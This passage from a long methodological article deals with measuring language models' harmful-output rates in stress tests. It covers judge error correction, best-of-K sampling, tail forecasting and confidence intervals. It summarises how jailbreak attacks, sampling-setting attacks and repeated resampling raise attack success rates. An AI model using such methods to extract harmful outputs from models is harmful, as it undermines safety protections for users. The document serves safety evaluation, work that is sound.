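| Flagged outputs that are harmless | about 7.5 | about 30 |
| Corrected harmful-output rate | 6.8% | 6.1% |

The rise of 5 percentage points disappears. The judge flagged 20 more outputs overall under stress, but by these estimates it flagged 22 or 23 more harmless outputs and two or three fewer harmful ones.

If the false positive rate had stayed at 2%, the corrected rate under stress would have been 12.5%, a rise of 5.7 points. When both error rates stay the same, the expected measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (TPR − FPR), so a judge that is better than chance shrinks the effect but doesn't reverse it. A change in the judge's error rates can create an apparent effect, hide a real one or reverse its direction.

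The example also shows why false positives matter at low rates. Over 90% of the outputs are harmless, so a small change in how often the judge flags them has a large effect on the measured rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the measured rate tends to be too high when the true rate is below FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR). For the judge at baseline, this threshold is about 17%, well above the rates that most refusal-trained models show on standard requests.

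### The uncertainty that the correction adds

An evaluator doesn't know the judge's error rates and has to estimate them by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a sample of outputs. Lee and colleagues use a formula that includes this extra uncertainty. If people have labeled $m_0$ harmless and $m_1$ harmful outputs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + (1-\hat{a})^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + \hat{a}^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}.$$

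The first term in the numerator comes from the limited number of test outputs, and the other two come from the limited number of human labels. Suppose the evaluator in the running example estimated the error rates from 100 harmless and 50 harmful outputs in each condition. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error, would be about 1.4 points for the raw baseline rate and 2.2 points for the corrected one. Under stress, it would be 1.7 points for the raw rate and 3.7 points for the corrected one.

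The corrected difference is a fall of 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 4.3 points if the two conditions are treated as independent. After the correction, the measured rise is weak evidence of harm, but a real rise of several points is still quite possible, so the result doesn't show that the stress is harmless.

Nearly all of the added uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, again because most of the outputs are harmless. Most additional labels should therefore go to harmless outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest using a small labeled pilot sample to decide how many outputs of each type to label. A narrow confidence interval can require many labels. In one of their examples, with a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.3 and a measured rate of 30%, getting a 95% interval narrower than 10 points takes roughly 200 labels even with unlimited test outputs.

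A weak judge greatly magnifies errors in the measured rate, because the formula for $\hat{a}$ divides by TPR − FPR. If a judge flags 60% of harmful outputs and 40% of harmless ones, for example, those errors become five times as large in $\hat{a}$. When the measured rate is below the estimated false positive rate, the formula gives a negative value, which evaluators normally replace with zero.

Lee and colleagues show that estimating the judge's error rates once and using them for every condition can work when the mix of outputs changes, provided that the judge's errors depend only on whether an output is truly harmful. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when that assumption fails, using judges that graded two models' answers to exam questions. The judges were much better at grading one model's biology answers than the other's. In one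 case, a comparison with shared error rates gave a difference in the wrong direction with high confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating TPR − FPR separately for each model and checking whether the values differ before using shared error rates. The same advice applies to the baseline and stress conditions in a stress test, where the assumption seems especially doubtful because the stress can change how the model writes.

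### Evidence that judge errors change

There is good evidence that a judge's error rates vary with the text it judges. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each of 100 answers in different styles. Human labellers had marked half of the original answers as harmful. The human labels stayed almost the same after the rewriting, but the judges' verdicts changed more.

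| Judge | Harmful answers missed: original | As a story | Harmless answers flagged: original | As a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The 24-point increase for HarmBench's judge amounts to 12 more missed answers out of 50 harmful ones, so the figures are rough. Bullet points made little difference, and a news style mainly affected HarmBench's judge.

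False positives could matter more than misses in a stress test, although misses get most of the attention. Suppose that a model's true rate is 6.8% and that a stress makes it write in a storytelling style without making it any more or less harmful. With the error rates in the table, the rate measured by HarmBench's judge would fall from about 26% to 17%, mostly because the judge would flag fewer harmless answers.

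An answer's length may also affect whether a judge recognizes it as harmful. When Eiras and colleagues added harmless text to the end of answers, the share of harmful answers that HarmBench's judge missed rose from 12% to as high as 94%, depending on how much text they added. A stress that makes a model's answers longer could therefore make the model seem safer.

The gap between two judges' results can also vary by model and attack. Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models and gave the resulting 5,269,564 outputs to two popular judges, HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT's trained model. StrongREJECT gave lower success rates, as they expected from its stricter definition. The gap reached 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models, and it varied considerably even among four models derived from Mistral 7B. This variation is harder to allow for than a constant gap, and it means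 that two evaluators could disagree about how much a given change to a model mattered simply because they chose different judges. The study had no human labels to establish which judge was more accurate.

Beyer and colleagues also found a case where an automated judge's errors changed a published conclusion. OpenAI researchers had compared o1, a 2024 model, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT's 313 requests. The judge rated about 87.5% of o1's answers safe and about 79% of Claude's. If the models were equally safe, a gap that large would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. By human labels, the figures were 92% and 90%, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 38% of the time. The judge had wrongly flagged safe answers from both models, but many more from Claude.

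A judge can be equally accurate on two systems with the same true rate of harmful outputs and still produce different measured rates. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate misses from false alarms, so evaluators need to report both error rates.

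### Are judges no better than a coin flip?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* claims that judges' accuracy on the outputs of attacked models is close to chance. The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench and ran them on four open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five attack settings, including plain requests with repeated sampling. They labeled 2,370 outputs themselves and paid for labels on another 4,272, for a total of 6,642, although the paper also gives the total as 6,442. They compared the human labels with those of four judges: HarmBench's classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge.

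On a subset of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, the judges were only slightly more accurate than guessing. The accuracy of HarmBench's judge fell as low as 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests. Changing the cutoff between harmless and harmful wouldn't have helped much. On Llama's outputs, JailJudge scored a random harmful output above a random harmless one with a probability between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

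These numbers need care because of how the researchers selected the outputs. To save labeling effort, they first ran StrongREJECT's trained model on every output and sent only those it flagged as harmful to human labelers. The sample therefore leaves out nearly all the easy cases, such as plain refusals. Because StrongREJECT had flagged every output in the balanced subset, its accuracy there would be exactly 50%, and any judge that makes similar decisions would also be close to 50%.

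Suppose that 900 of 1,000 outputs are plain refusals and StrongREJECT flags the other 100, half of them wrongly. A second judge that recognizes every refusal but guesses on the flagged outputs would be 95% accurate overall and 50% accurate on the flagged ones. Because the near-chance result comes from the hard cases, it gives little evidence of a judge's accuracy on all the outputs of a stress test. It also gives no information about harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labeled them.

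Judges did better in Mu's comparison, which tested six of them on 400 answers that included refusals. JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate at 92.3%, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT's rubric and 88.3% for HarmBench's classifier. On a second set of 330 answers without refusals, StrongREJECT's rubric was 93% accurate. Only 73 of those answers were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that called everything harmless would have been 78% accurate. Still, the result suggests that leaving out refusals doesn't by itself reduce judges to guessing. The lower accuracy in the other study is probably due in large part to selecting outputs that a judge had already flagged, though the two studies also used different models, attacks and versions of StrongREJECT.

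The audit does provide strong evidence about false positives. Among the outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, it counts 5,205 as harmless and 1,437 as harmful. The paper gives the percentages the other way around, as 22% harmless and 78% harmful, but it also reports that the number of outputs fell as the harm rating rose, which fits the counts. If the counts are right, people judged 78% of the flagged outputs harmless. Many of these outputs came from attacks that sample thousands of answers, and each extra answer is another chance for a false positive.

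One study adjusted attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful. For one model, this moved the attack with the highest measured success rate to last place. Precision takes less work to estimate than the other error rates because people only have to read flagged outputs. But the adjusted rate still leaves out harmful outputs that the judge missed, so in the running example it would be 6.1% at baseline and 5.5% under stress, slightly below the corrected rates of 6.8% and 6.1%.

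### Agreement among judges

When one judge is unreliable, taking a vote among several helps if their errors are independent, but judges often make the same mistakes. On some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. One judge that was 54% accurate overall was right on only 17% of the outputs that the other three all got wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, its accuracy on those outputs would have stayed near 54%.

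In Erez and colleagues' tests, the majority verdict of three language-model judges matched the reference 88.1% of the time, slightly less often than the best judge alone (89.3%). The two weaker judges sometimes outvoted the best one.

Agreement rates can also look impressive for a trivial reason. Suppose that two judges each flag 8 of 400 outputs and that only 2 of those are the same. They disagree on 12 outputs and agree on the other 388, or 97%. Yet they would agree on about 96% by chance, simply because both label nearly everything harmless. Cohen's kappa allows for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance, it is

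$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

which is about 0.23 here, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ran into this when it compared two judges on a model with a basic safety prompt. Harmful outputs were extremely rare, so raw agreement was high while kappa was lower. A baseline near zero will often produce the same pattern, and a high agreement rate at baseline is therefore poor evidence that the judges will agree under stress.

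### Checking the judge in each condition

People usually defend automated judges as the only practical option. Beyer and colleagues, who criticize current judges, present this defense as an alternative view, which holds that language is ambiguous, that no set of rules will cover every case, and that researchers can keep improving judges as their definitions get more precise. At one minute per output, a person would need over 40 years of full-time work to read the 5.27 million outputs in Beyer and colleagues' study.

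This is a good argument for using automated judges in large studies, but not for using them unchecked. It is weaker for a small stress test. The running example has 800 outputs, which one person could read in about 13 hours at the same speed.

For larger tests, Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 outputs by hand for each new attack or defense. Each stress condition and the baseline should be checked the same way. A random sample of 100 would give a reasonable idea of the judge's false positive rate, but at the rates in the example it would contain only about six or seven harmful outputs, far too few to estimate how many the judge misses.

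A more efficient approach is to read every flagged output and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the evaluator reads the 52 outputs flagged under stress and finds that 22 are harmful, then reads 100 of the 348 unflagged ones and finds one more. Scaling the sample up to all 348 gives about 3.5 missed harmful outputs, for a total of 25.5, or 6.4% of the 400 outputs. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the sample count, since a second harmful output would raise it to 7.2%. But it doesn't assume that the judge behaves the same way in both conditions. The readers also shouldn't know which condition an output came from, because their expectations might affect the labels.

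Using more than one judge is still worthwhile if the evaluator reports each judge's results separately. Beyer and colleagues suggest HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT, with exact settings for each. If the harmful-output rate rises under stress according to only one judge, the outputs on which the two disagree are the obvious ones to read first. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack. For a stress test, this means reporting the true and false positive rates under each condition, and the number of human labels used to estimate them, so that readers can redo the correction.

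*A Coin Flip for Safety* offers another remedy: keeping only requests whose answers are easy to judge. Selecting 41 of the paper's 100 requests raised average accuracy to 70% on the balanced data. This makes the measurements more reliable, but it also changes the mix of requests being tested. Propaganda may be harder to judge than violence, for example, and a test that dropped the hard requests could miss a stress that mainly affected answers to propaganda requests.

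## Sampling settings and repeated attempts

A measured rate also depends on the sampling settings and the number of answers sampled per request. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, 50 AdvBench requests and sampled one answer to each. None of their three judges flagged any of the answers. When the same model got the same requests, worded the same way, but with 100 answers sampled for each, a rough manual check found at least one successful answer for about 42% of the requests.

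### Temperature and greedy decoding

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score $z_i$ for every token that could come next, and the software that runs the model turns these scores into probabilities:

$$\Pr(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

$T$ is the temperature. Raising it shifts probability from the most likely tokens to less likely ones. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always picking that token is called greedy decoding.

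Suppose a model can open its answer to a harmful request in only two ways, and at a temperature of 1 it opens with a refusal 95% of the time and with compliance 5% of the time. The probability of the compliant opening rises to 19% at a temperature of 2 and falls to 0.3% at 0.5, and under greedy decoding that opening never appears. Software often discards unlikely tokens as well. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. If that total is 90%, the refusal alone is enough to reach it, so the compliant opening is discarded even at a temperature of 1.

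Evaluators like greedy decoding because it takes little compute and is nearly repeatable. But it gives each request a result of 0 or 1, which doesn't show how close the model was to answering differently. If every request in the running example had an 8% chance of a harmful answer, greedy decoding might well produce 400 refusals and a rate of zero. People using the model at ordinary settings would still get about 32 harmful answers for every 400 requests.

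The error can also go the other way, since greedy decoding may always comply with a request that sampling would sometimes refuse. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), the two kinds of error roughly cancelled out. Greedy answers succeeded 16.4% of the time and single sampled answers 14.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. A greedy rate can therefore be a decent estimate of the average, but it can't show whether a refused request had a 0.01% or a 40% chance of a harmful answer.

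Greedy decoding, in which a model picks only its most likely token, isn't perfectly repeatable either. Chouldechova and colleagues sometimes got different answers to the same request when using it, possibly because of low-precision arithmetic and because they had split the model across several processors. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that answers flipped between refusing and complying at a rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1, and that testing each prompt once misclassified 7.6% of prompts. It recommends temperature 0 where safety is critical, but the developer of an open-weight model can't enforce that because whoever runs the model sets the temperature. It therefore makes sense to test at a temperature people actually use. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, used 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open-weight models.

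### One-shot and best-of-K rates

The one-shot rate is the harmful-output rate when each request gets a single sampled answer. The best-of-K rate is the share of requests for which at least one of $K$ sampled answers is harmful. ("Best" is from the attacker's point of view.)

Let $p$ be the chance that one sampled answer to a particular request is harmful. The chance that it is harmless is $1-p$. If the answers are independent draws, as they are when each comes from a fresh conversation, the chance that all $K$ are harmless is $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one harmful answer is therefore

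$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 1\%$, this is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90. Requests differ in $p$, so the rates for a whole population of requests are averages over it:

$$\text{one-shot} = \mathbb{E}[p], \qquad \text{best-of-}K = \mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^K\right].$$

The best-of-K rate depends on how $p$ varies from request to request, which the one-shot rate doesn't measure. Two models can both have a one-shot rate of 2% but very different best-of-50 rates. If every request to the first model has $p = 2\%$, its best-of-50 rate is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. If 2% of requests to the second model always get a harmful answer and the rest never do, its best-of-K rate is 2% for any K.

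These two cases are the extremes, so a one-shot rate of $r$ is compatible with any best-of-K rate from $r$ to $1-(1-r)^K$. For the 8% baseline in the running example, the best-of-50 rate could be between 8% and 98.5%.

A stress can even move the two rates in opposite directions. Suppose that at baseline every request has an 8% chance of getting a harmful answer on each attempt, and that under stress 13% of requests always get one while the others never do. The one-shot rate rises from 8% to 13%, but the best-of-50 rate falls from 98.5% to 13%.

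Beyer, Scholten and colleagues gave 100 unmodified HarmBench requests to a Llama 3 8B model that had extra training to resist attacks, and sampled up to 1,000 answers to each. They counted a request as a success if StrongREJECT's trained judge scored any of its answers above 0.5.

| Model | Temperature | 1 answer | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.7 | 7% | 19% | 32% | 45% |
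| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 | 7% | 16% | 35% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 12% | 31% | 44% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 12% | 31% | 56% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B, hardened | 0.7 | 1% | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Llama 3 8B, hardened | 1.0 | 1% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

If all requests had the same $p$, Llama 3.1's one-shot rate of 12% would imply a best-of-100 rate of almost 100%. The measured rates of 44% and 56% mean that $p$ varies widely between requests. Temperature made no visible difference to the one-shot rates, but at 1,000 answers the higher temperature gave a higher rate for all three models.

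The number of answers sampled per request can also change how models rank. Under an automated attack, Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one answer per request (25% against 32%) but less safe with 50 (73% against 65%).

### The comparison of 0.89 with 0.31

Chouldechova and colleagues trace a published conclusion to a mix-up between these two rates. In 2023 Huang and colleagues proposed an attack that changes only the sampling settings, not the request. They reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.31 for Zou and colleagues' attack, which searches for text to add to the request and had been tested on AdvBench. They concluded that their attack was more effective.

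Huang and colleagues tried 49 combinations of settings and sampled eight answers with each, or 392 answers per request. A scoring model then picked the answer that looked most harmful, and the judge labeled that one. The rival attack spent 500 steps improving its added text and then sampled a single answer. In effect, 0.89 is a best-of-392 rate and 0.31 is a one-shot rate. A request with a 1% chance of a harmful answer on each attempt has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have given the rival attack 392 attempts, using the texts it had tried during those 500 steps.

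They also re-ran the experiment to test whether the sampling settings mattered. They sampled 49 answers to each of the same 100 requests under every setting, so that they could calculate both the one-shot and best-of-49 rates. On Llama 2 13B, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings allowed more randomness. At higher temperatures, $p$ fell for many requests but rose for others from practically zero to slightly above it. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but the small increases greatly raised the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts. The pattern was less clear for the 7B model, whose one-shot rate rose more noticeably with temperature.

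In another test, they took the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreaks and sampled 50 answers to each from Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 2.0, without any jailbreak. The best-of-50 rate was 0.83. Chu and colleagues had given their jailbreaks about 50 attempts each and reported 0.88 for the most successful one on this model, with most of the others below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little, but repeated sampling without a jailbreak was apparently at least about as effective as most of the jailbreaks.

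The 0.83 is a poor estimate of how often the model does harm, because many of those 160 requests break no rule. The temperature of 2.0 is another reason for doubt. When Beyer, Scholten and colleagues raised the temperature for Llama 3.1 8B, the best-of-1,000 rate peaked near 1.0 and then dropped sharply as the answers became incoherent. Chouldechova and colleagues used Huang and colleagues' judge, which was known to sometimes flag answers made up entirely of placeholder symbols, so some of their successes at 2.0 may be garbled text. Still, they argue convincingly that anyone reporting a best-of-$K$ rate for an attack should first show that the attack beats plain resampling with the same $K$.

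### False positives over many attempts

False positives add up over repeated attempts. The judge in the running example flags 2% of harmless answers at baseline. If a model never produced a harmful answer and the judge's mistakes were independent, the judge would still flag at least one of 50 answers for 64% of requests. The formula is the same as before, with the false positive rate in place of $p$.

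| False positive rate | 1 answer | 10 answers | 50 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 63% |

A judge that is accurate enough for a one-shot test can therefore be too inaccurate for a best-of-1,000 test. If the stress also raised the false positive rate to 8%, as in the earlier example, the measured best-of-50 rate would rise from 64% to 98% even if no answer were harmful. Real mistakes aren't independent, because a judge tends to repeat an error on similar answers. The false positives are therefore concentrated in fewer requests, and the measured rate rises more slowly than in the table.

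Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers per request and found a best-of-100 rate of 42% when grading by hand. Automated methods gave higher rates. Searching for refusal phrases gave 100%, a trained classifier gave 80%, and a language model with StrongREJECT's instructions gave 50%. Some of the flagged answers were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

One remedy is to keep sampling until a request has several flagged answers, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends because a single flagged answer is weak evidence that the model complied. At that study's precision of about 22%, and again assuming independent mistakes, five flagged answers would include at least one harmful answer 71% of the time, and ten would include one 92% of the time.

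Beyer, Scholten and colleagues found a milder problem when two people graded 400 flagged answers. The judge was right about 59% of the greedy answers and 54% of the sampled answers where no other answer to the same request was flagged. Most successful requests had several flagged answers, so correcting for false positives lowered the best-of-50 rates only slightly, from 73% to 70% for Gemma 3 1B under the attack mentioned above. This correction is also too small if the judge misclassifies all the answers to a request in the same way.

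Another source of error is the judge. If the judge is a language model running at a temperature above 0, it may give different verdicts on the same answer. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes asking it several times and counting a success only if every verdict is "harmful". This makes random false positives less likely, but it doesn't help when the judge consistently misreads an answer. It also misses more harmful answers. If a judge catches a certain harmful answer 90% of the time, five independent verdicts will all be "harmful" only 59% of the time.

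### Bounding a failure that never appeared

Suppose an evaluator samples $n$ independent answers and none is harmful. The true rate may still be above zero. The usual upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is a one-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Beyer and colleagues use in their position paper to show how uncertain results from small request sets are. For 400 harmless answers, the bound is about 0.75%.

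If the 400 answers were each to a different, randomly chosen request, the bound means that the one-shot rate across requests is probably below 0.75%. Even then, every request might have a $p$ just under 0.75%, and nearly all of them would produce a harmful answer within 1,000 attempts. If all 400 answers were to the same request, the bound applies only to that request. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless answers, so researchers have looked for ways to forecast rare failures from smaller samples.

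### Forecasting from the tail

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast what happens when a model receives many more requests than the evaluator tested. They estimate $p$ for each test request and look at the highest values. Let $Q(n)$ be the value of $p$ that only one request in $n$ exceeds. They assume that, for large $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-\gamma},$$

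where $c$ and $\gamma$ are constants that they estimate from the ten highest values in the test. Under this rule, each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln Q$ by the same factor. Suppose that one request in 100 has a $p$ above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a $p$ above 1%. Then $-\ln Q$ has gone from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of two-thirds. Continuing the pattern, one request in 10,000 should have a $p$ above 4.6%, and one in 100,000 above 13%.

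The rule comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many draws follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues chose one of these, the Gumbel distribution, partly by analogy with the way a model's prediction error falls during training.

They tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models from 2024, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest $p$ among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some misses were very large, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. This is an advantage because underestimating is the more dangerous mistake.

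Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which anyone with the model's weights can compute in a single pass. This measurement leaves out every other way of phrasing the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers per request and searched them for a telltale keyword. In that test, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest $p$ would exceed 0.5.

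*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the requests fixed and forecasts the effect of more attempts. The obvious method, using each request's share of harmful answers as $p$ in $1-(1-p)^K$, gives too low a rate because a request with no harmful answers in 100 attempts gets an estimate of exactly zero. A request with $p = 0.5\%$ has a 61% chance of getting that estimate, yet it would almost certainly produce a harmful answer within 1,000 attempts.

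They assume instead that the values of $p$ follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and fit it to the counts of successes. For large $K$, the share of requests with no successes then shrinks in proportion to $K^{-a}$. For example, if the best-of-100 rate is 60% and $a = 0.3$, the share with no successes falls from 40% after 100 attempts to $40\% \times 10^{-0.3}$, or 20%, after 1,000, so the forecast best-of-1,000 rate is 80%. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge on 159 HarmBench requests, forecasts of the best-of-1,000 rate from 100 attempts were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the obvious method.

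### Where the forecasts could fail

The beta forecast always approaches 100% because the assumed curve leaves no requests with $p$ exactly zero. This is technically right when sampling includes all tokens, since every possible text then has some probability. But top-k and top-p sampling can make a harmful answer impossible. If half the requests could never fail, the true rate would level off at 50% while the forecast kept rising. An evaluator can check for this by fitting the curve to the first 50 attempts and comparing its forecast with the result after 200, although a good match doesn't rule out a later plateau.

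Feng, Liu and colleagues also checked their forecasts against the judge's verdicts at 1,000 attempts rather than against human labels. The small error shows that they can predict how often the judge will flag something. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the best-of-1,000 rate was 98% with one judge and 88% with another, a much larger gap than the forecasting error for either. False positives alone could push the measured rate towards 100%, and an accurate forecast of that rate would include them.

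The tail method has a similar weakness, because the ten requests with the highest measured $p$ may include some whose harmless answers the judge often mistakes for harmful ones. These requests would affect the whole forecast. Reading the flagged answers to all ten takes little work and would help catch such errors. With only ten points, the forecast also varies considerably from one set of test requests to another, and Jones and colleagues don't give uncertainty ranges. Repeating the forecast on random halves of the requests would show roughly how much it varies.

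The forecasts also make two assumptions that are harder to check. They assume that later requests will resemble the test requests, which may be reasonable for ordinary use, but attackers change their wording when something doesn't work, and Jones and colleagues leave such attackers out. They also assume that the same pattern continues beyond the data, though Jones and colleagues tested it over at most three orders of magnitude. If one request in a million triggers some unrelated fault, a sample of 1,000 requests would probably show no sign of it. The forecasts seem good enough to show that a clean test result is not reassuring, but I wouldn't use them to certify a model as safe.

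### Choosing a rate and matching the budget

The one-shot rate at common settings is the right measure of what ordinary users get. It is also the natural first measure for a stress test, preferably with several answers per request to show how $p$ varies. Repeated answers make the estimate for each request more precise, but they can't replace a larger set of requests. The best-of-K rate is better suited to measuring what someone can get by trying repeatedly, as anyone can with an open-weight model. A developer who wants to know whether any of a million users will get a harmful answer needs the chance of at least one failure across all their requests, which can be high even when every $p$ is tiny.

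No single $K$ is correct for a persistent attacker, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting success against the number of attempts. One set of saved answers is enough for the whole curve. If $c$ of $N$ answers to a request are harmful, an unbiased estimate of its chance of failing within $K \le N$ attempts is

$$1 - \binom{N-c}{K}\bigg/\binom{N}{K}.$$

With 2 harmful answers out of 100 and $K = 50$, this gives 75%. Putting $p = 2\%$ into the simpler formula gives 64%. Estimates made that way are too low on average, for the same reason as in the forecasts.

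Whatever the value of $K$, both sides of a comparison need the same number of answers per request. On Vicuna 7B, an older open-weight model, Nguyen and colleagues first allowed a fiction-based attack one answer per request and an attack that rewords requests up to 25. The rewording attack scored 64% and the fiction-based attack 32%. When each was allowed at most five answers, the rewording attack scored 16% and the fiction-based attack 66%. The change also cut the rewording attack from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

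Attacks that sample the same number of answers can also use different amounts of computation. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues calculated that one step of Zou and colleagues' attack takes about as much computation as sampling 92 answers of 256 tokens. The usual procedure runs hundreds of steps and then samples one answer. Running fewer steps and sampling more answers raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same total computation.

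The right number of attempts in a stress test depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Suppose rounding the weights doubles a model's speed, so someone with a fixed amount of computing time gets 100 attempts instead of 50. An evaluator who wants to know whether rounding changed the model's behavior should compare best-of-50 rates for both versions. If the evaluator wants to know whether rounding made misuse easier, it is better to compare the original's best-of-50 rate with the rounded version's best-of-100 rate.

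## Confidence intervals and tests for a change in the rate

In the running example, 32 of 400 answers were harmful at baseline and 52 under stress. If the evaluator repeated the test with 400 new requests of the same kind, both counts would change somewhat even though the model was the same. Before attributing the 20 extra harmful answers to the stress, the evaluator needs to know how large such chance differences usually are.

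Much of the current advice on this goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an Anthropic guide that applies standard methods from other sciences to language-model tests. It treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger, unseen population, which corresponds to $\mathcal{D}$ in the threat model. Published work often omits the calculation. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of over 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 40 safety-research papers and finds statistical methods in 10% of them, including papers that reported only measures such as precision.

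### An interval for a single rate

Suppose that the requests are independent draws from the population and that each gets one answer. The number of harmful answers then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin, and the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

For 32 harmful outputs out of 400, the standard error is 1.36 percentage points. Miller's 95% confidence interval is the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here is 5.3% to 10.7%. The 95% refers to the method. If many evaluators each ran such a test, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate.

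The calculation relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples approximately follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The approximation is poor when harmful answers are rare. With 2 harmful answers in 400, the lower limit is negative, and with none the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, even though the true rate may be higher.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every value of $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error calculated from $p$ and not from $\hat{p}$. With $z = 1.96$, its limits are

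$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, and its upper limit is the rate at which the observed count or a lower one would.

| Harmful answers | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
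|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 400 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.95% | 0% to 0.92% |
| 2 of 400 | −0.2% to 1.2% | 0.1% to 1.8% | 0.1% to 1.8% |
| 32 of 400 | 5.3% to 10.7% | 5.7% to 11.1% | 5.5% to 11.1% |
| 52 of 400 | 9.7% to 16.3% | 10.1% to 16.7% | 9.9% to 16.7% |

The upper limit of 0.92% for 0 of 400 is higher than the 0.75% given earlier because the earlier bound was one-sided. It allowed a 5% chance of error in one direction, while a two-sided interval allows 2.5% in each direction.

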